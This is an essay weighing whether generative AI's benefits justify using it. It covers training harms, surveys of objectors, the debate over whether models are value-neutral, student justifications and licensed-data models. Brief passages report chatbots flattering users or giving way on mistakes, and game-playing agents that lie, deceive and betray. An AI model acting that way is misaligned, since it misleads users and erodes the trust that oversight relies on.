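# Can the Good That Generative AI Does Justify Using It?

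## What the question is and where the harms arise

Generative AI refers to computer systems that produce text, images, code or sound after training on large collections of mostly human-made material. People use systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to draft letters, write programs, revise for exams and work through scientific papers. Many people also object to these systems on moral grounds, and much of what they object to happened before the systems reached users. In their account, companies took the work of writers and artists without asking, paid people badly to sort disturbing material, and built data centres that harm the climate. The ethical question is whether, if these charges are true, the good that the tools do can still justify a person using them, or a school or firm buying licences for them.

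The charges attach to different stages in the life of a model, and a user stands in a different relation to each stage.

### How a company makes and runs a model

To build a language model, a developer first collects an enormous amount of text, such as web pages, books, news articles, forum posts and program code. Image and music models need pictures and recordings. Automated programs copy much of this material from public websites, and some comes from archives the developer has licensed. Software then removes duplicates, spam and some of the offensive material. The people who wrote the text usually find out afterwards, if at all.

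Training comes next. A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. The parameters start out random, so the output is gibberish. The training software feeds in a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable. It repeats this across trillions of words and word fragments. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) contrasts this method with older machine learning, which depended on examples that people had labelled one by one. A generative model learns the structure of the data itself, well enough to produce new samples that resemble it. The quality of the result therefore depends on the human work in the training data, which is why creators feel they have a claim. Training also occupies thousands of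 specialised chips for weeks or months, and the chips need electricity and cooling.

After this stage, a model can continue text plausibly, but it answers questions unreliably and will produce abuse as readily as advice. Developers therefore pay data workers to write sample answers, pick the better of two answers, and label violent or sexual material to train filters that catch it. Further training adjusts the model's parameters to favor the kind of answer the workers preferred. AI systems now do some of the rating, but they have not replaced the workers.

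After release, each request to the company's model goes to a data centre, where chips repeat the calculation through the parameters for every word fragment of the reply. An ordinary request doesn't change the parameters, so it takes nothing further from the writers whose books were used in training, though a chatbot that searches the web does fetch pages anew. Each request uses electricity and, in many data centres, water for cooling. The company may also keep the conversation and train a later model on it. Some developers publish the parameters, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can download such an open-weight model and run it at home without sending the company anything.

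### Four places of harm

The alleged harms enter in making the model, in running it, in paying its maker, and in what the user does with the output.

The harms and wrongs of making a model come from the taking of training material, the data work, the hardware and the energy used for training. They have already happened by the time someone opens the app. The user can't undo them, and declining to use the model returns nothing to a novelist or a data worker. Users affect such harms, if at all, by adding to the demand for the next model, and how much one person adds is disputed.

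Running a model causes some harm with every use, and the user has a direct but small influence on how much. The harm comes mainly from the use of electricity, water and data-centre capacity, and depends on how often a person uses a model and for what. Generating a long video takes far more computation than generating a short paragraph, and a large model uses more than a small one.

Paying the maker is a separate matter from either. A subscription gives a company money it can spend on the next round of training and on anything else it does that critics think harmful. Free use also helps the company, though less obviously, through advertising, conversations it can train on, and user numbers it can show to investors. A user can choose between companies or pay none of them.

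The user has the most control over the output. Someone can use a model to fake a photograph or cheat in a course, and carelessness also does harm. In Fortune (2026), a lawyer named Bloch worries that colleagues will file citations that a chatbot made up. These harms would be possible even if making the model had wronged nobody.

The same use of a model can involve harm in some of these places and not in others. Suppose someone runs an open-weight model on her home computer. She may pay the developer nothing, and she pays for the electricity herself. If she uses the model to tidy up her own notes, the output harms no one. But the harms done in producing the model are the same as for any other user of it. The objection that users enrich bad companies therefore hardly applies to her, but the objection to how the developer got the training material applies in full, if it applies to users at all.

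### Questions that people run together

People arguing about generative AI often mix up four questions: whether AI companies acted wrongly, whether a given use is permissible, whether a person ought to refuse to use it at all, and whether an institution should ban it.

A court can settle part of the question of whether the companies acted wrongly without deciding anything about users, because that question is about the companies' own conduct. Whether a use is permissible depends on more than that conduct. A nurse with no interpreter at hand might use a chatbot to put discharge instructions into a patient's language, while a man might generate a hundred joke pictures to pass an afternoon. Even if they use the same model, with the same harms involved in making it, someone could approve of the nurse's use and not the man's. Someone could also think that the developer wronged thousands of novelists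 and that the nurse did nothing wrong. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay as her own cheats even if the developer behaved impeccably.

Refusal means declining, on moral grounds, all or nearly all use of generative AI. Saying that people have a duty to refuse is a much stronger claim than saying that some uses are wrong, because the duty has to cover the nurse as well. It is also stronger than saying that refusal is admirable. Many people give up meat or flying as a personal stand without believing that everyone else acts wrongly, and a person can refuse generative AI in the same way.

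An institutional ban raises issues that an individual's choice does not. It binds people who disagree with the reasons for it, somebody has to enforce it, and it may most burden those who rely on the tools most, such as a student with dyslexia. An institution can also have good reasons for a ban that are unrelated to the harms above, just as a school can forbid calculators in an arithmetic test without thinking them immoral. And a university might permit a tool that many of its members think it wrong to use, because it prefers to leave the decision to them.

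Part of the confusion comes from mistaking a single reason for a verdict on the whole question. Philosophers call a reason *pro tanto* when it counts for or against an act but other reasons can outweigh it. Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and that morning her father needs someone to drive him to hospital. The promise is a pro tanto reason to help the friend. But *all things considered*, meaning once every reason is given its due weight, she ought to drive her father. The promise still matters even though it is outweighed, so she should ring the friend and perhaps carry boxes on Sunday.

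A defender of generative AI can therefore grant that the mistreatment of data workers counts against using a model, and still think the nurse should use it. Defenders and critics then disagree about how strong that reason is, whether it applies to a user who mistreated nobody, and what reasons there are for using the model. Some critics go further and deny that the question should be settled by weighing reasons at all.

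### How many people object

Many people are uneasy about generative AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll in which 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. The same people split almost evenly on whether AI was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally. Some of them must therefore think that AI benefits them but harms society, and these are the people for whom using it poses an ethical problem. TechRadar's *It's not just you* describes a YouGov poll in which 42% of adults in Britain, and 55% of those aged 18 to 24, said they would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could.

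People can dislike a technology without thinking it wrong to use, and there is less survey data on the latter view. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports on a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees, half of whom used AI in their work at least a few times a year. Among employees who had AI available at work but never used it, 43% said they were ethically opposed. The same share cited worries about privacy and security, and 46% preferred their current way of working. Habit and privacy were also common reasons among infrequent users. According to Gallup, ethical objections and doubts about whether the tools are useful distinguished the complete non-users.

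The 43% describes only people who have access to the tool but don't use it, so it does not carry over to everyone who avoids AI. In Verasight's *"I don't need it" is the top reason Americans skip AI*, a summer 2025 survey of 517 American non-users, 53% gave having no need for AI as a main reason, 27% its impact on society and 12% its impact on the environment. The wording of the question matters a good deal, since it is easier to agree that one is ethically opposed than to name ethics as a main reason. Some surveys cannot pick up moral objections at all. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 51% of US adults never use chatbots, but the five possible reasons it offered them did not include a moral objection to the technology.

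Fear of being judged for using AI was one of Pew's five reasons, and only 14% of non-users gave it. People do seem to judge AI users. *A Costly Co-Pilot?* reports four studies in three countries, with 1,219 participants, who rated the moral character of people who did a task with AI below that of people who did it unaided. The paper's explanation is that AI users appear to have made less effort. This moral complaint is unrelated to how companies make the models.

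Open questions show more clearly what objectors have in mind. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 868 scientists who program for their research, nearly all at American universities. They asked only those who had never tried AI programming tools, or had tried them and given up, to explain why. Of the 210 written answers, 45 (21%) raised ethical concerns. Just as many expressed a wish to become self-reliant programmers, and lack of need, wasted time and inaccurate code each came up about 40 times. The 45 are only about one in twenty of the whole sample, which was a convenience sample recruited largely through mailing lists and professional networks. But they raised ethical concerns without being prompted by a list of reasons, and the count leaves out any qualms among scientists who used the tools,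 because they were never asked the question.

In those 45 answers, O'Brien and colleagues counted 25 mentions of the environment and 24 of the practices of AI companies; an answer could include both. One scientist wrote that the impacts were not "worth the small amount of time they would save me". This scientist was weighing harms against benefits, and someone who stood to save much more time could reach a different conclusion. Another wrote that "the training of AI is basically theft", an objection that does not depend on how much time AI saves.

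Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) studied this difference in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*. They recruited 197 people online and showed each of them five possible uses of AI. One group saw AI in jobs that humans now do, such as lawyer, schoolteacher or telemarketer, and the other saw personal health tools, from medical advice to recipe suggestions. Participants said whether each system should be developed, whether they would use it, and why. The researchers sorted the explanations into cost-benefit reasoning, which looks to expected results, and rule-based reasoning, which treats the act as right or wrong in itself. Rule-based reasoning appeared more often where people rejected a use. Some of the rules were about keeping a human in roles that call for empathy. The study bears only indirectly on the ethics of use, because the researchers didn't ask whether using the system would be wrong,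 and a person can think a tool should never have been developed and still see no harm in using it now that it exists.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by de Mello and colleagues, found that between 6% and 44% of Americans in representative samples opposed AI outright, depending on the application. Most of those opponents held their view regardless of consequences. Moral conviction also predicted behaviour. When participants returned 75 or 573 days later for a task in which using AI would have helped them, a one standard deviation increase in their earlier moralization scores was associated with 42% lower use. In a summary reposted by Marginal Revolution (2026), de Mello and colleagues conclude that an opponent who moves from one practical reason to another is feeling rather than thinking.

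That may be true of some opponents, but their indifference to consequences is weak evidence of it. Opponents said they would not change their minds even if AI proved safe and beneficial. Someone who refuses to buy shirts made with forced labour would say the same if told the shirts were safe and comfortable, because a product's benefits do not address a complaint about how a company made it. The finding does suggest that many opponents will keep their view despite evidence of benefits, whether or not they are right to.

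There are four competing positions on whether using generative AI is justified. The first is that a model is a morally neutral tool, so only what people do with it can be good or bad. The second is that the wrongs done in producing a model are part of what it is, so nobody can use it without some involvement in them. The third is that the harms are real but the good the tools do outweighs them. The fourth is that people may use the tools if they also work to change how companies make and run them.

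## The view that a generative model is a neutral tool

People who think a model is morally neutral usually compare it to a hammer. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky as reportedly saying that a hammer "doesn't care" whether someone uses it to build a house or crush a skull. On this view, if one person uses a chatbot to write a letter of condolence and another uses it to write a fraudulent email, the praise or blame belongs to them and not to the chatbot. Users therefore need only consider what they mean to do with the output and whom it might hurt.

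The comparison shows that a hammer has good and bad uses, but not that artifacts contain no values, because a thing can have several uses even if its designer cared mainly about one. Some cities, for example, put bars across benches to stop homeless people from lying down, though anyone can still sit there or rest a shopping bag. A defender therefore needs an argument for the general claim that technical artifacts contain no moral values, so only their uses can be good or bad. Philosophers call this the *value neutrality thesis*. Its best-known defence is the philosopher Joseph Pitt's 2014 paper "Guns don't kill, people kill".

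### Pitt's challenge

In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument that artifacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense. In this reconstruction, if an artifact contained values in any interesting sense, it would be possible to identify them empirically from the artifact, and nobody can do this.

Pitt spends most of his effort on the second premise. He imagines a drawing of a highway overpass that critics regard as racist. "Please point to the place where we see the value," he writes. Someone might point to the height of the overpass, but that is a distance like others in the drawing, such as the depth of the roadbed, and nothing marks it as a value. Pitt finds no values in the finished bridge either, since it consists of bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. He also points out that people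 see different things in the same object. The president of Virginia Tech sees the university's football stadium as a symbol of prestige, while the players see it as a step towards a professional career, so it is unclear whose values the stadium would contain.

Pitt defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. By this definition a bridge has no values, and if the man who ordered it was a racist, the racism was his. Pitt grants that engineers rely on their values, for instance when they choose between a safer and a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling. But he finds this point trivial, because all human decisions involve values. He also suspects that people who blame technology are trying to escape blame themselves.

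A language model seems an even better example for Pitt than an overpass, because it consists of billions of numbers and nobody could identify any one of them as politeness.

### Bridges, dikes and guns

Pitt took the example of the overpass from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In 1980 Winner argued that the New York planner Robert Moses had deliberately built the bridges over Long Island's parkways too low for buses, so that Black people who relied on public transport could not reach the beaches. Winner's evidence came from Robert Caro's biography of Moses. Bernward Joerges and others have since disputed that evidence.

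The dispute weakens the story as history but does little to support the neutrality thesis. Pitt claims that artifacts *cannot* contain values, so, as Heyndels points out, even a merely possible bridge of this kind would refute him. Heyndels also takes the dispute to show that the purpose behind a bridge can be studied empirically, since historians argue about Moses's purpose by checking sources and comparing explanations. This holds even if their findings go against Winner.

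Kroes and van de Poel (2014) argue in *Can technology embody values?* that a sea dike embodies safety, because its function is to protect people from floods and that function is hard to separate from the value of safety. They contrast the dike with a knife, whose function is to cut, which is separate from whatever good or evil someone achieves by cutting. The dike example works because a dike has only one function, and that function is good in itself. A general-purpose language model is more like the knife, since producing text is not in itself good or bad.

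Another reply concerns the gun in Pitt's title. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that a gun changes the situation by making the person holding it a potential gunman and his opponent a potential victim, so the agency behind a shooting lies in the man and the gun together. Miller also rejects the neutrality thesis, but he doubts that this argument will persuade anyone who doesn't already agree, because it depends on what holding a gun is like, and that varies. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years of military service in a non-combat role, and to him it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, found the power intoxicating and knew that sooner or later he would pull the trigger. Arguments from the experience of using a chatbot have the same weakness, since some people feel that it leads them along and others feel that they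 are looking something up.

### When an artifact embodies a value

Miller wants a test that does not depend on anyone's feelings. He begins by disputing Pitt's first premise, that values in an artifact must be identifiable. Moses's bridges, if Winner is right about them, worked so well because hardly anyone noticed their purpose. A blind woman might value excellence in archery without being able to recognise a good archer.

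Heyndels rejects this part of the case because something can be identifiable without being identifiable by everyone. A programmer could tell from Twitter's code whether it boosts the owner's posts, even though someone who can't program could not. Miller has shown that some values are hard to spot, but he would need to show that there is one nobody could ever find. This seems right, and it means that anyone who claims an artifact contains values should be able to produce some evidence of them.

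Against Pitt's second premise, Miller proposes that an artifact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and if there is no other reasonable justification for those features. The bars on the bench meet all three conditions, provided that they aren't useful as armrests. Most disputes will be about the last condition, since a manufacturer can nearly always think of another reason for the features. Miller also answers the charge of triviality, arguing that a bridge stays in place even though the decision behind it may be forgotten or reversed. Moses's bridges would go on keeping buses out long after most Americans had turned against segregation.

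Miller observes that a danger sign promotes safety only if it is legible, but Heyndels thinks Pitt could agree and still insist that the metal and paint are neutral with respect to safety. Heyndels thinks the mistake is to treat an artifact as only a physical object. Even a complete physical description of a hammer would not tell us whether it was a good hammer or a broken one, because we would also need to know its function, which is something researchers routinely study. Functions usually come from somebody's intentions, which people can approve or condemn. If designers gave a thing a bad purpose and most of its users put it to that purpose, Heyndels thinks there is enough evidence to say that it embodies something bad.

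He also counts harmful functions that nobody intended. In 2009 two people showed in a video that an HP camera tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's. Even if no one at the company wanted this, the camera contributed to an existing inequality.

Miller and Heyndels have the stronger argument, but it shows only that some artifacts contain values. That is enough to refute the claim that artifacts never can, and as Heyndels says, a critic can accept that others are neutral. Whether a language model is neutral depends on the model.

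### Applying the test to a language model

Miller's principle concerns physical features, so a defender might object that any values are in the text a model produces, not in the machine. Miller considers the same objection about sexist video games and replies that content can't exist without some physical form, so the two are not as separate as the objection requires. In a language model, the relevant features are the parameters, which computers store physically. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to add certain behaviours, and one can ask why they added each one.

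The clearest case is a model refusing a request, as chatbots normally do when someone asks how to make nerve gas. Refusing has a value-laden function, preventing harm, and the further training changed the parameters so that the model would perform it. Predicting text doesn't require refusing, and refusing makes the model less useful to the person asking. The behaviour therefore passes the test. Its function is the same even if the company only wants to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, because the company avoids them by preventing harm.

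Flattery is harder to classify. Chatbots sometimes praise a poor poem, or give way when a user insists on a mistake. This could be a side effect of training on the preferences of paid raters, if the raters liked answers that agreed with them. In that case the developer gave the flattery no function, and Miller's principle doesn't apply. But if the developer discovers the flattery and keeps it because flattered customers come back, it now has the function of serving the company, even though it somewhat weakens the user's grasp of the truth. An outsider often can't tell which has happened. Heyndels's account covers accidental flattery too, as it covers the camera.

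A generative model's tone is only partly neutral. Patient, orderly prose needs no moral justification, because people find it easier to follow, but a habit of giving both sides of a political question reflects a particular idea of fairness.

Defaults are another difficulty for the view that a generative model is neutral. If a user asks for a story about a nurse and gives no details, the model has to make the nurse a man or a woman and set the story somewhere. It can't avoid having defaults, so we can't infer values from their existence. But a developer who trains the model to vary the nurse's sex has made a choice that only a value would justify.

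That leaves grammar, translation, arithmetic and programming. These help with almost any purpose, good or bad, so they have an obvious justification that involves no particular moral value. They fail the test, and the comparison with a hammer works fairly well for them.

Failing the test doesn't prove that they are neutral, because Miller offers his principle only as a sufficient condition. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* gives a reason for caution. Its researchers asked a 2021 version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model with very little of the further training described above, to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from different cultures. The model's summary of Australia's firearm policy recast it as a threat to liberty. Summarising is an ability one would call general, and it is unlikely that anyone trained the model to present Australian gun law that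 way. The researchers interpreted the outputs themselves, so their examples show that such shifts occur but not how common they are.

A generative model's values probably come from its training text. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a model that learns to imitate human arguments also learns the values implicit in them. In *From tech wars to tech culture wars?*, Koenig and Rone (2026) likewise observe that values often enter AI systems without anyone intending it.

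Questionnaires suggest that the later training matters as well. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared human survey data with about 150,000 queries to models. The answers changed somewhat when the researchers repeated a question, but those of advanced models clustered around a narrow, idealised set of values and lacked the variety found among people. The paper attributes this to developers' efforts to make models "stable and controllable tools". If so, the obedience that makes a chatbot seem like a mere tool results partly from value-laden training. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Compared with those Americans, most models gave more weight to care and fairness than to authority, loyalty and sanctity, and each company's larger models were further from the human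 answers than its smaller ones. Questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how a model will behave when someone asks it to tidy up a report, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model is a neutral tool.

Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, use Pitt's own definition to argue against him. For Pitt, having a value means preferring some state of affairs and acting to bring it about. A bridge does neither, but an AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision) ranks its options and picks one.

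Swoboda and Lauwaert support this with Pan and colleagues' results from 134 text adventure games, in which a player can often get ahead by lying, stealing or killing. One agent had an "artificial conscience", a second model that scored actions for immorality and made the agent less likely to choose bad ones. This agent behaved better than one without the conscience on ten measures, but worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. In another comparison, instructions to behave morally improved a language-model agent on every measure except deception, where it did slightly worse.

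The result with the instructions is equally consistent with Pitt's view, because the experimenters wrote the morality into the prompt, so the values came from the people using the model. The artificial conscience is better evidence against that view, because it is part of the system. Pitt could still reply that ranking an option is not endorsing it, and Swoboda and Lauwaert do not claim that these agents have beliefs or consciousness. Their standard is whether a design gives good reason to expect results in line with some value, and a commercial chatbot is not neutral by that standard.

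This is not an objection to using a generative model. A model that declines to explain nerve gas is better than one that explains it to everybody, and Miller himself thinks people should generally prefer technologies that embody good values.

### Tools, agents and blame

Whether a chatbot is a tool is a separate question from whether it is neutral. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) argues that AI is a tool and should stay under human control. She is responding to the historian Yuval Harari, who calls AI an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan says an agent must act with forethought and intention, and regulate and reflect on its own conduct, which current machines can't do. She also rejects calling AI a collaborator, since collaboration requires partners of similar standing. But she does not call AI neutral, and she warns that people could lose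 some of their autonomy if they come to depend on the logic built into these tools.

In *Generative AI is not just a tool for learning*, Garvey (2026) argues that the word "tool" hides that danger. The word implies that the user is in control and places all the responsibility on her, so universities discuss responsible use and forget about the companies. Meanwhile, a chatbot structures explanations, emphasises some interpretations and suggests what to think about next. Garvey cites an experiment by Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, who described crime in a fictional city to some participants as a beast and to others as a plague. Those who read about a beast tended to recommend policing and punishment, while those who read about a plague were more likely to favour social reform. Only 2% mentioned the metaphor when they explained their answers.

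The experiment supports Garvey's point about the word "tool" better than his point about chatbots. It shows that a metaphor can influence people without their noticing, but it didn't test whether a chatbot can. Still, he and Margaryan disagree less than their titles suggest. Garvey also objects to statements such as "Grok is racist", because they excuse users and companies. Both want people to remain responsible, but they disagree about whether calling AI a tool helps. In *If a hammer was like AI*, Axbom (2023) accepts that AI is a tool but objects to people saying it is *just* a tool, because the word "just" is a way to avoid accountability.

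Pitt's worry about people who blame machines is reasonable. A lawyer who files citations that a chatbot made up can't excuse himself by blaming the chatbot, because he signed the document and could have checked them. But Miller points out that the neutrality thesis can also serve as an excuse, since arms dealers say they merely supply neutral tools. Heyndels, who thinks artifacts can embody values, still assigns responsibility to people, including careless designers. The developer's share of the blame does not reduce the lawyer's.

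How much blame a user deserves depends partly on what she could have noticed. Checking whether a court case exists takes a few minutes, but detecting a slant in the summary of a long foreign law may require reading the law, which the summary was meant to spare her. It is fair to hold her responsible for using a summary where errors would be serious, but it would be harsh to blame her for the slant itself, which the developer was better placed to find. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests has taken on part of the developer's role and responsibility.

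### How students justify their use

Kim, Toyama and colleagues (2026), in *It's OK Because*, studied how people apply such arguments to themselves. They interviewed 20 undergraduates from 12 American universities for about an hour each. All had said they used AI for writing assignments at least sometimes. The researchers also collected the students' chat logs, along with 14 course policies on AI and five finished essays. They identified 23 justifications from the interviews and sorted them into six classes.

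| Class | Typical justifications |
|---|---|
| No victim | AI text has no human author to steal from |
| Small contribution by AI | The task was busywork, or the help was like permitted help |
| Student's work beforehand | The ideas, instructions or sources were mine |
| Student's work afterwards | I paraphrased it or checked it, or it sounds like me |
| No responsibility | Everyone does it, the teacher doesn't care, or the AI did it |
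| Benefit | It saved time, taught me something or improved my grade |

The most common justification was that the work was busywork. The one closest to the hammer argument was that AI does the same job as support colleges already allow, such as a writing centre, a proofreader, Grammarly or Google. One student said that ChatGPT did the same for her as a writing coach who suggested ideas.

That comparison may be sound for some uses. If a course allows a grammar checker, it should probably also allow a chatbot that corrects the same errors. But colleges allow grammar checkers and writing coaches on the understanding that the student does the writing, and in this case ChatGPT wrote the text that expanded the idea. Whether a course should allow a tool depends on which part of the work the tool takes over, and whether the assignment was meant to give the student practice in that part.

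Some students treated the model as a tool for one purpose and as an agent for another. One said that he had "dictated" what it should give him, so the result was his. Another said that if there was any plagiarism, "AI is the one plagiarizing". Kim and colleagues found that students claimed ownership of the text when it might earn them credit and distanced themselves from it when it might get them into trouble. Fifteen of the 20 moved between justifications during the interview, sometimes contradicting themselves, and several admitted that they hadn't thought about the ethics before. A sample of 20 users can't show how common this is among students, and a justification can be true even if someone thought of it afterwards. But a student can't consistently claim both that the model is only a tool and that it committed the plagiarism.

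The students who saw no victim made a different mistake. One reasoned that he had stolen nobody's idea because the text "wasn't written by another human". That may be true of the paragraph he copied, but he overlooked the people whose writing the developer used to train the model.

### What neutrality would leave open

Even if every reply to Pitt fails and a language model is as neutral as a hammer, that would show only that people, not the model, are to blame when someone misuses it. It would not show anything about how the model was made. A hammer stolen from a neighbour is as neutral as one bought from a shop, but whether the thief may build a shed with it depends on the theft, not on the hammer's properties or his promise to use it well.

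The complaints about training material and data work are of this kind, so a critic could accept Pitt's whole argument and still think it wrong to use ChatGPT. But the critic has to explain why those wrongs should count against a user who, unlike the man with the hammer, took nothing from anyone.

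## The view that the harms are built into how the models are made

Some critics think that however useful a model is, a user cannot separate it from how companies make and run it. In *Can AI Be Made Ethical?* (2026), the software developer Tim Bray concedes that a language model can write good, well-tested code faster than he can. He expects to spend days on boring test code that he would like a computer to write, but he still declines to use a model. He thinks companies built the models on systematic theft from artists and scientists, and that the models' energy use sets back the fight against climate change. He also calls the models "tools of class war", because the companies hope to replace hundreds of millions of office workers and already pay data workers badly for depressing work.

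Improving the models would not resolve any of these complaints, and it would worsen the one about jobs, because employers can replace more people with a tool that works better.

### What the critics object to

Eugen Rochko, who led the social network Mastodon until 2025, keeps a list of his objections to large language models, *Objections to "AI"*, to save himself time arguing. He says people put their work online to be seen and praised and to add to a common store of knowledge, not to provide material for replacing them. He also objects that the models waste energy, move power to the few billionaires who own them, and fill the web with misleading pictures, such as baby peacocks that look nothing like real ones.

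He also lists harms to users and their culture: people lose skills they stop practising, they no longer seek out collaborators, and everything starts to look the same. These complaints would apply even if the developer had wronged nobody in making the model, and they apply to some users more than others. Someone who asks for a translation from a language she was never going to learn, for example, loses no skill by it.

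In *Acting ethically in an imperfect world*, a 2026 post on the blog Smashing Frames, tante makes the more sweeping claim that capable language models require "a logic of dominance" and disregard for the consent of the people whose work goes into them. Some people hope to liberate the models by making them open source. Tante replies by asking what the case for "open source violence" would be.

In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, the linguist Emily Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney (2026) criticize people who share many of these worries but still use the tools, with care. They call this position an "untenable middle ground". Careful users say they verify every output and are not losing their skills. Bender and Muldowney ask how they could know, and add that such users set a risky example for people they themselves consider in danger. Other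 defenders point to people with unmet needs, such as those who can't get health advice. Bender and Muldowney accept that the needs are real, but argue that this doesn't show that a chatbot meets them or is worth the harm it does. They also think anyone who insists the tools are "not all bad" ends up "carrying water" for the companies.

The point about needs is sound, but it can't settle the question without evidence of how well the tools work. The challenge to careful users is stronger for some claims than for others. A programmer can test the code she gets, but she could easily fail to notice that she is getting worse at writing code herself. Bender and Muldowney may be right that publicly defending the nurse with the discharge instructions helps the company whose chatbot she uses. But that is a reason to be careful about what one says, and the nurse can use the chatbot without publicly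 defending it.

### From the company's wrongs to the user

Bender and Muldowney complain that people hear criticism of the systems as an accusation that users are bad people. They say their critique concerns the systems, the companies behind them and the governments those companies influence, and does not rest on users' personal ethics.

This distinction is fair, but it leaves open whether a user should stop using generative AI. If the criticism applies only to companies and governments, it gives her no reason to stop. If it does give her a reason, she may be acting wrongly when she ignores it, even though she is not a bad person. People often do wrong because they are under pressure or haven't thought about what they are doing, and we don't usually think they are bad people for it.

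Bender and Muldowney suggest that people who are thinking of using a chatbot consider what need it fills, which values are at stake, and how else they could meet that need. They ask journalists whether the outcome is "so valuable that it outweighs the ethical problems". By asking this, they accept that the harms count against use but can be outweighed, and a journalist could honestly answer yes. She would then hold the middle position that the essay calls untenable. Bender and Muldowney presumably expect the answer to be no almost every time, but then their position depends on evidence about harms and benefits.

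Schuurkes (2026), in *On the acceptance of GenAI*, connects the user to the harms more directly. He says that by using generative AI he would accept, among other things, that companies trained the models on stolen data, that exploited workers labelled it, that data centres damage the environment, and that big technology companies gain power. Accepting these things could mean admitting that they happen, putting up with them, or approving of them. People who refuse to use AI also admit that they happen. Using a chatbot doesn't show approval, since a user can campaign against the company at the same time. Schuurkes respects people whose circumstances force them to accept these things, so he probably means putting up with them. Whether it is wrong to put up with a harm depends on how the user is involved in it, which varies across the items on his list.

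### Four meanings of "built in"

Suppose a woman rents a large house whose builder never paid the bricklayers. Its old oil boiler pollutes the street every winter, and the landlord spends her rent on evicting people elsewhere. A neighbour tells her that nobody could build a house that size without cheating the bricklayers. She could describe each of these wrongs as built into the house, but she should respond to them differently.

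Someone who lives in a house whose builder cheated the bricklayers doesn't cheat them again by living there. The obvious remedy is for somebody to pay the bricklayers, and the cheating is no reason to avoid the house next door, whose builder paid everyone. Likewise, if companies wronged writers and data workers when they made a model, that supports compensating them. It may also support refusing to use that model, if it is wrong to benefit from what others did. It does not count against a model made without such wrongs. But the objection can also apply to later versions of the original model, because developers often train a new version starting from the old one's parameters.

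Like the boiler, which does fresh damage whenever she turns it on, a model uses more electricity and water each time it runs. She can heat fewer rooms, or the landlord can replace the boiler. Similarly, the harms from a model's electricity and water use are a reason to use it less, choose a smaller model and build cleaner power stations. They justify refusing to use it at all only if even a small amount of use does too much damage. They also apply to a model whose developer asked everyone's permission. Bray had hoped that providers could share the cost of training big open-weight models, but he was shocked to learn that most of the energy goes into answering requests, so sharing the training would save little.

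If the neighbour is right, paying these bricklayers won't protect the next ones, and people should live in smaller houses. The neighbour's view corresponds to tante's claim that any capable model requires disregard for consent. That claim supports the strongest conclusion, that people should give up capable models altogether, and if it is true, reforming how companies collect training material is pointless. But the claim is about what developers can do, so it could turn out to be false.

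An objection to who owns the models is a reason to change their ownership, not to abandon them. Rochko makes this kind of objection when he criticises billionaires for owning the new "means of production". *Acting materialistically in an imperfect world* (2026), a reply to tante, agrees that critics have real complaints about consent and exploited labour, but it treats models as means of production and says the important question is who owns them. The objection supports public or common ownership and, until then, not paying the present owners, for instance by running an open-weight model at home. But Bray's worry about jobs is only partly about AI companies, because an employer who replaces ten clerks with a free model saves their wages even though no AI company earns anything.

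### Testing whether capable models need unconsented work

According to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), most large-scale training still uses mass-collected material with little regard for licences. The paper names Olmo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, as an exception that uses ethically collected data. That description is too generous, because the training collection described in *Olmo 3* (2025) comes mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of copied web pages. Olmo's developers publish their data, which lets outsiders inspect it, but publishing a copied page doesn't mean they had its author's permission.

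Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, made a much stricter attempt, gathering eight terabytes of text that was either out of copyright or licensed for anyone to use, change and share for any purpose. It came from 30 sources, including research papers, old books, American patents, British parliamentary debates, program code and the transcripts of more than a million videos. They left out sources where someone other than the owner might have attached the licence. They also left out text written by language models, because it is unsettled whether anyone can freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

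They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma and compared them with models of similar size that other developers had trained for as long on unlicensed text. The scores below are for the Comma model that was trained longer and come from its own page, *Comma v0.1-2T*.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Programming (HumanEval) | Average of 11 tests |
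|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| OLMo Twin | 28.2 | 73.4 | 18.2 | 51.6 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |

Comma did about as well as its rivals overall, and much better than Meta's Llama 2 at programming. It was clearly worse at choosing a sensible continuation for an everyday scene. Kandpal and colleagues note that this ability depends heavily on text such as personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport. Such text is scarce in their collection because the people who write it don't usually attach an open licence.

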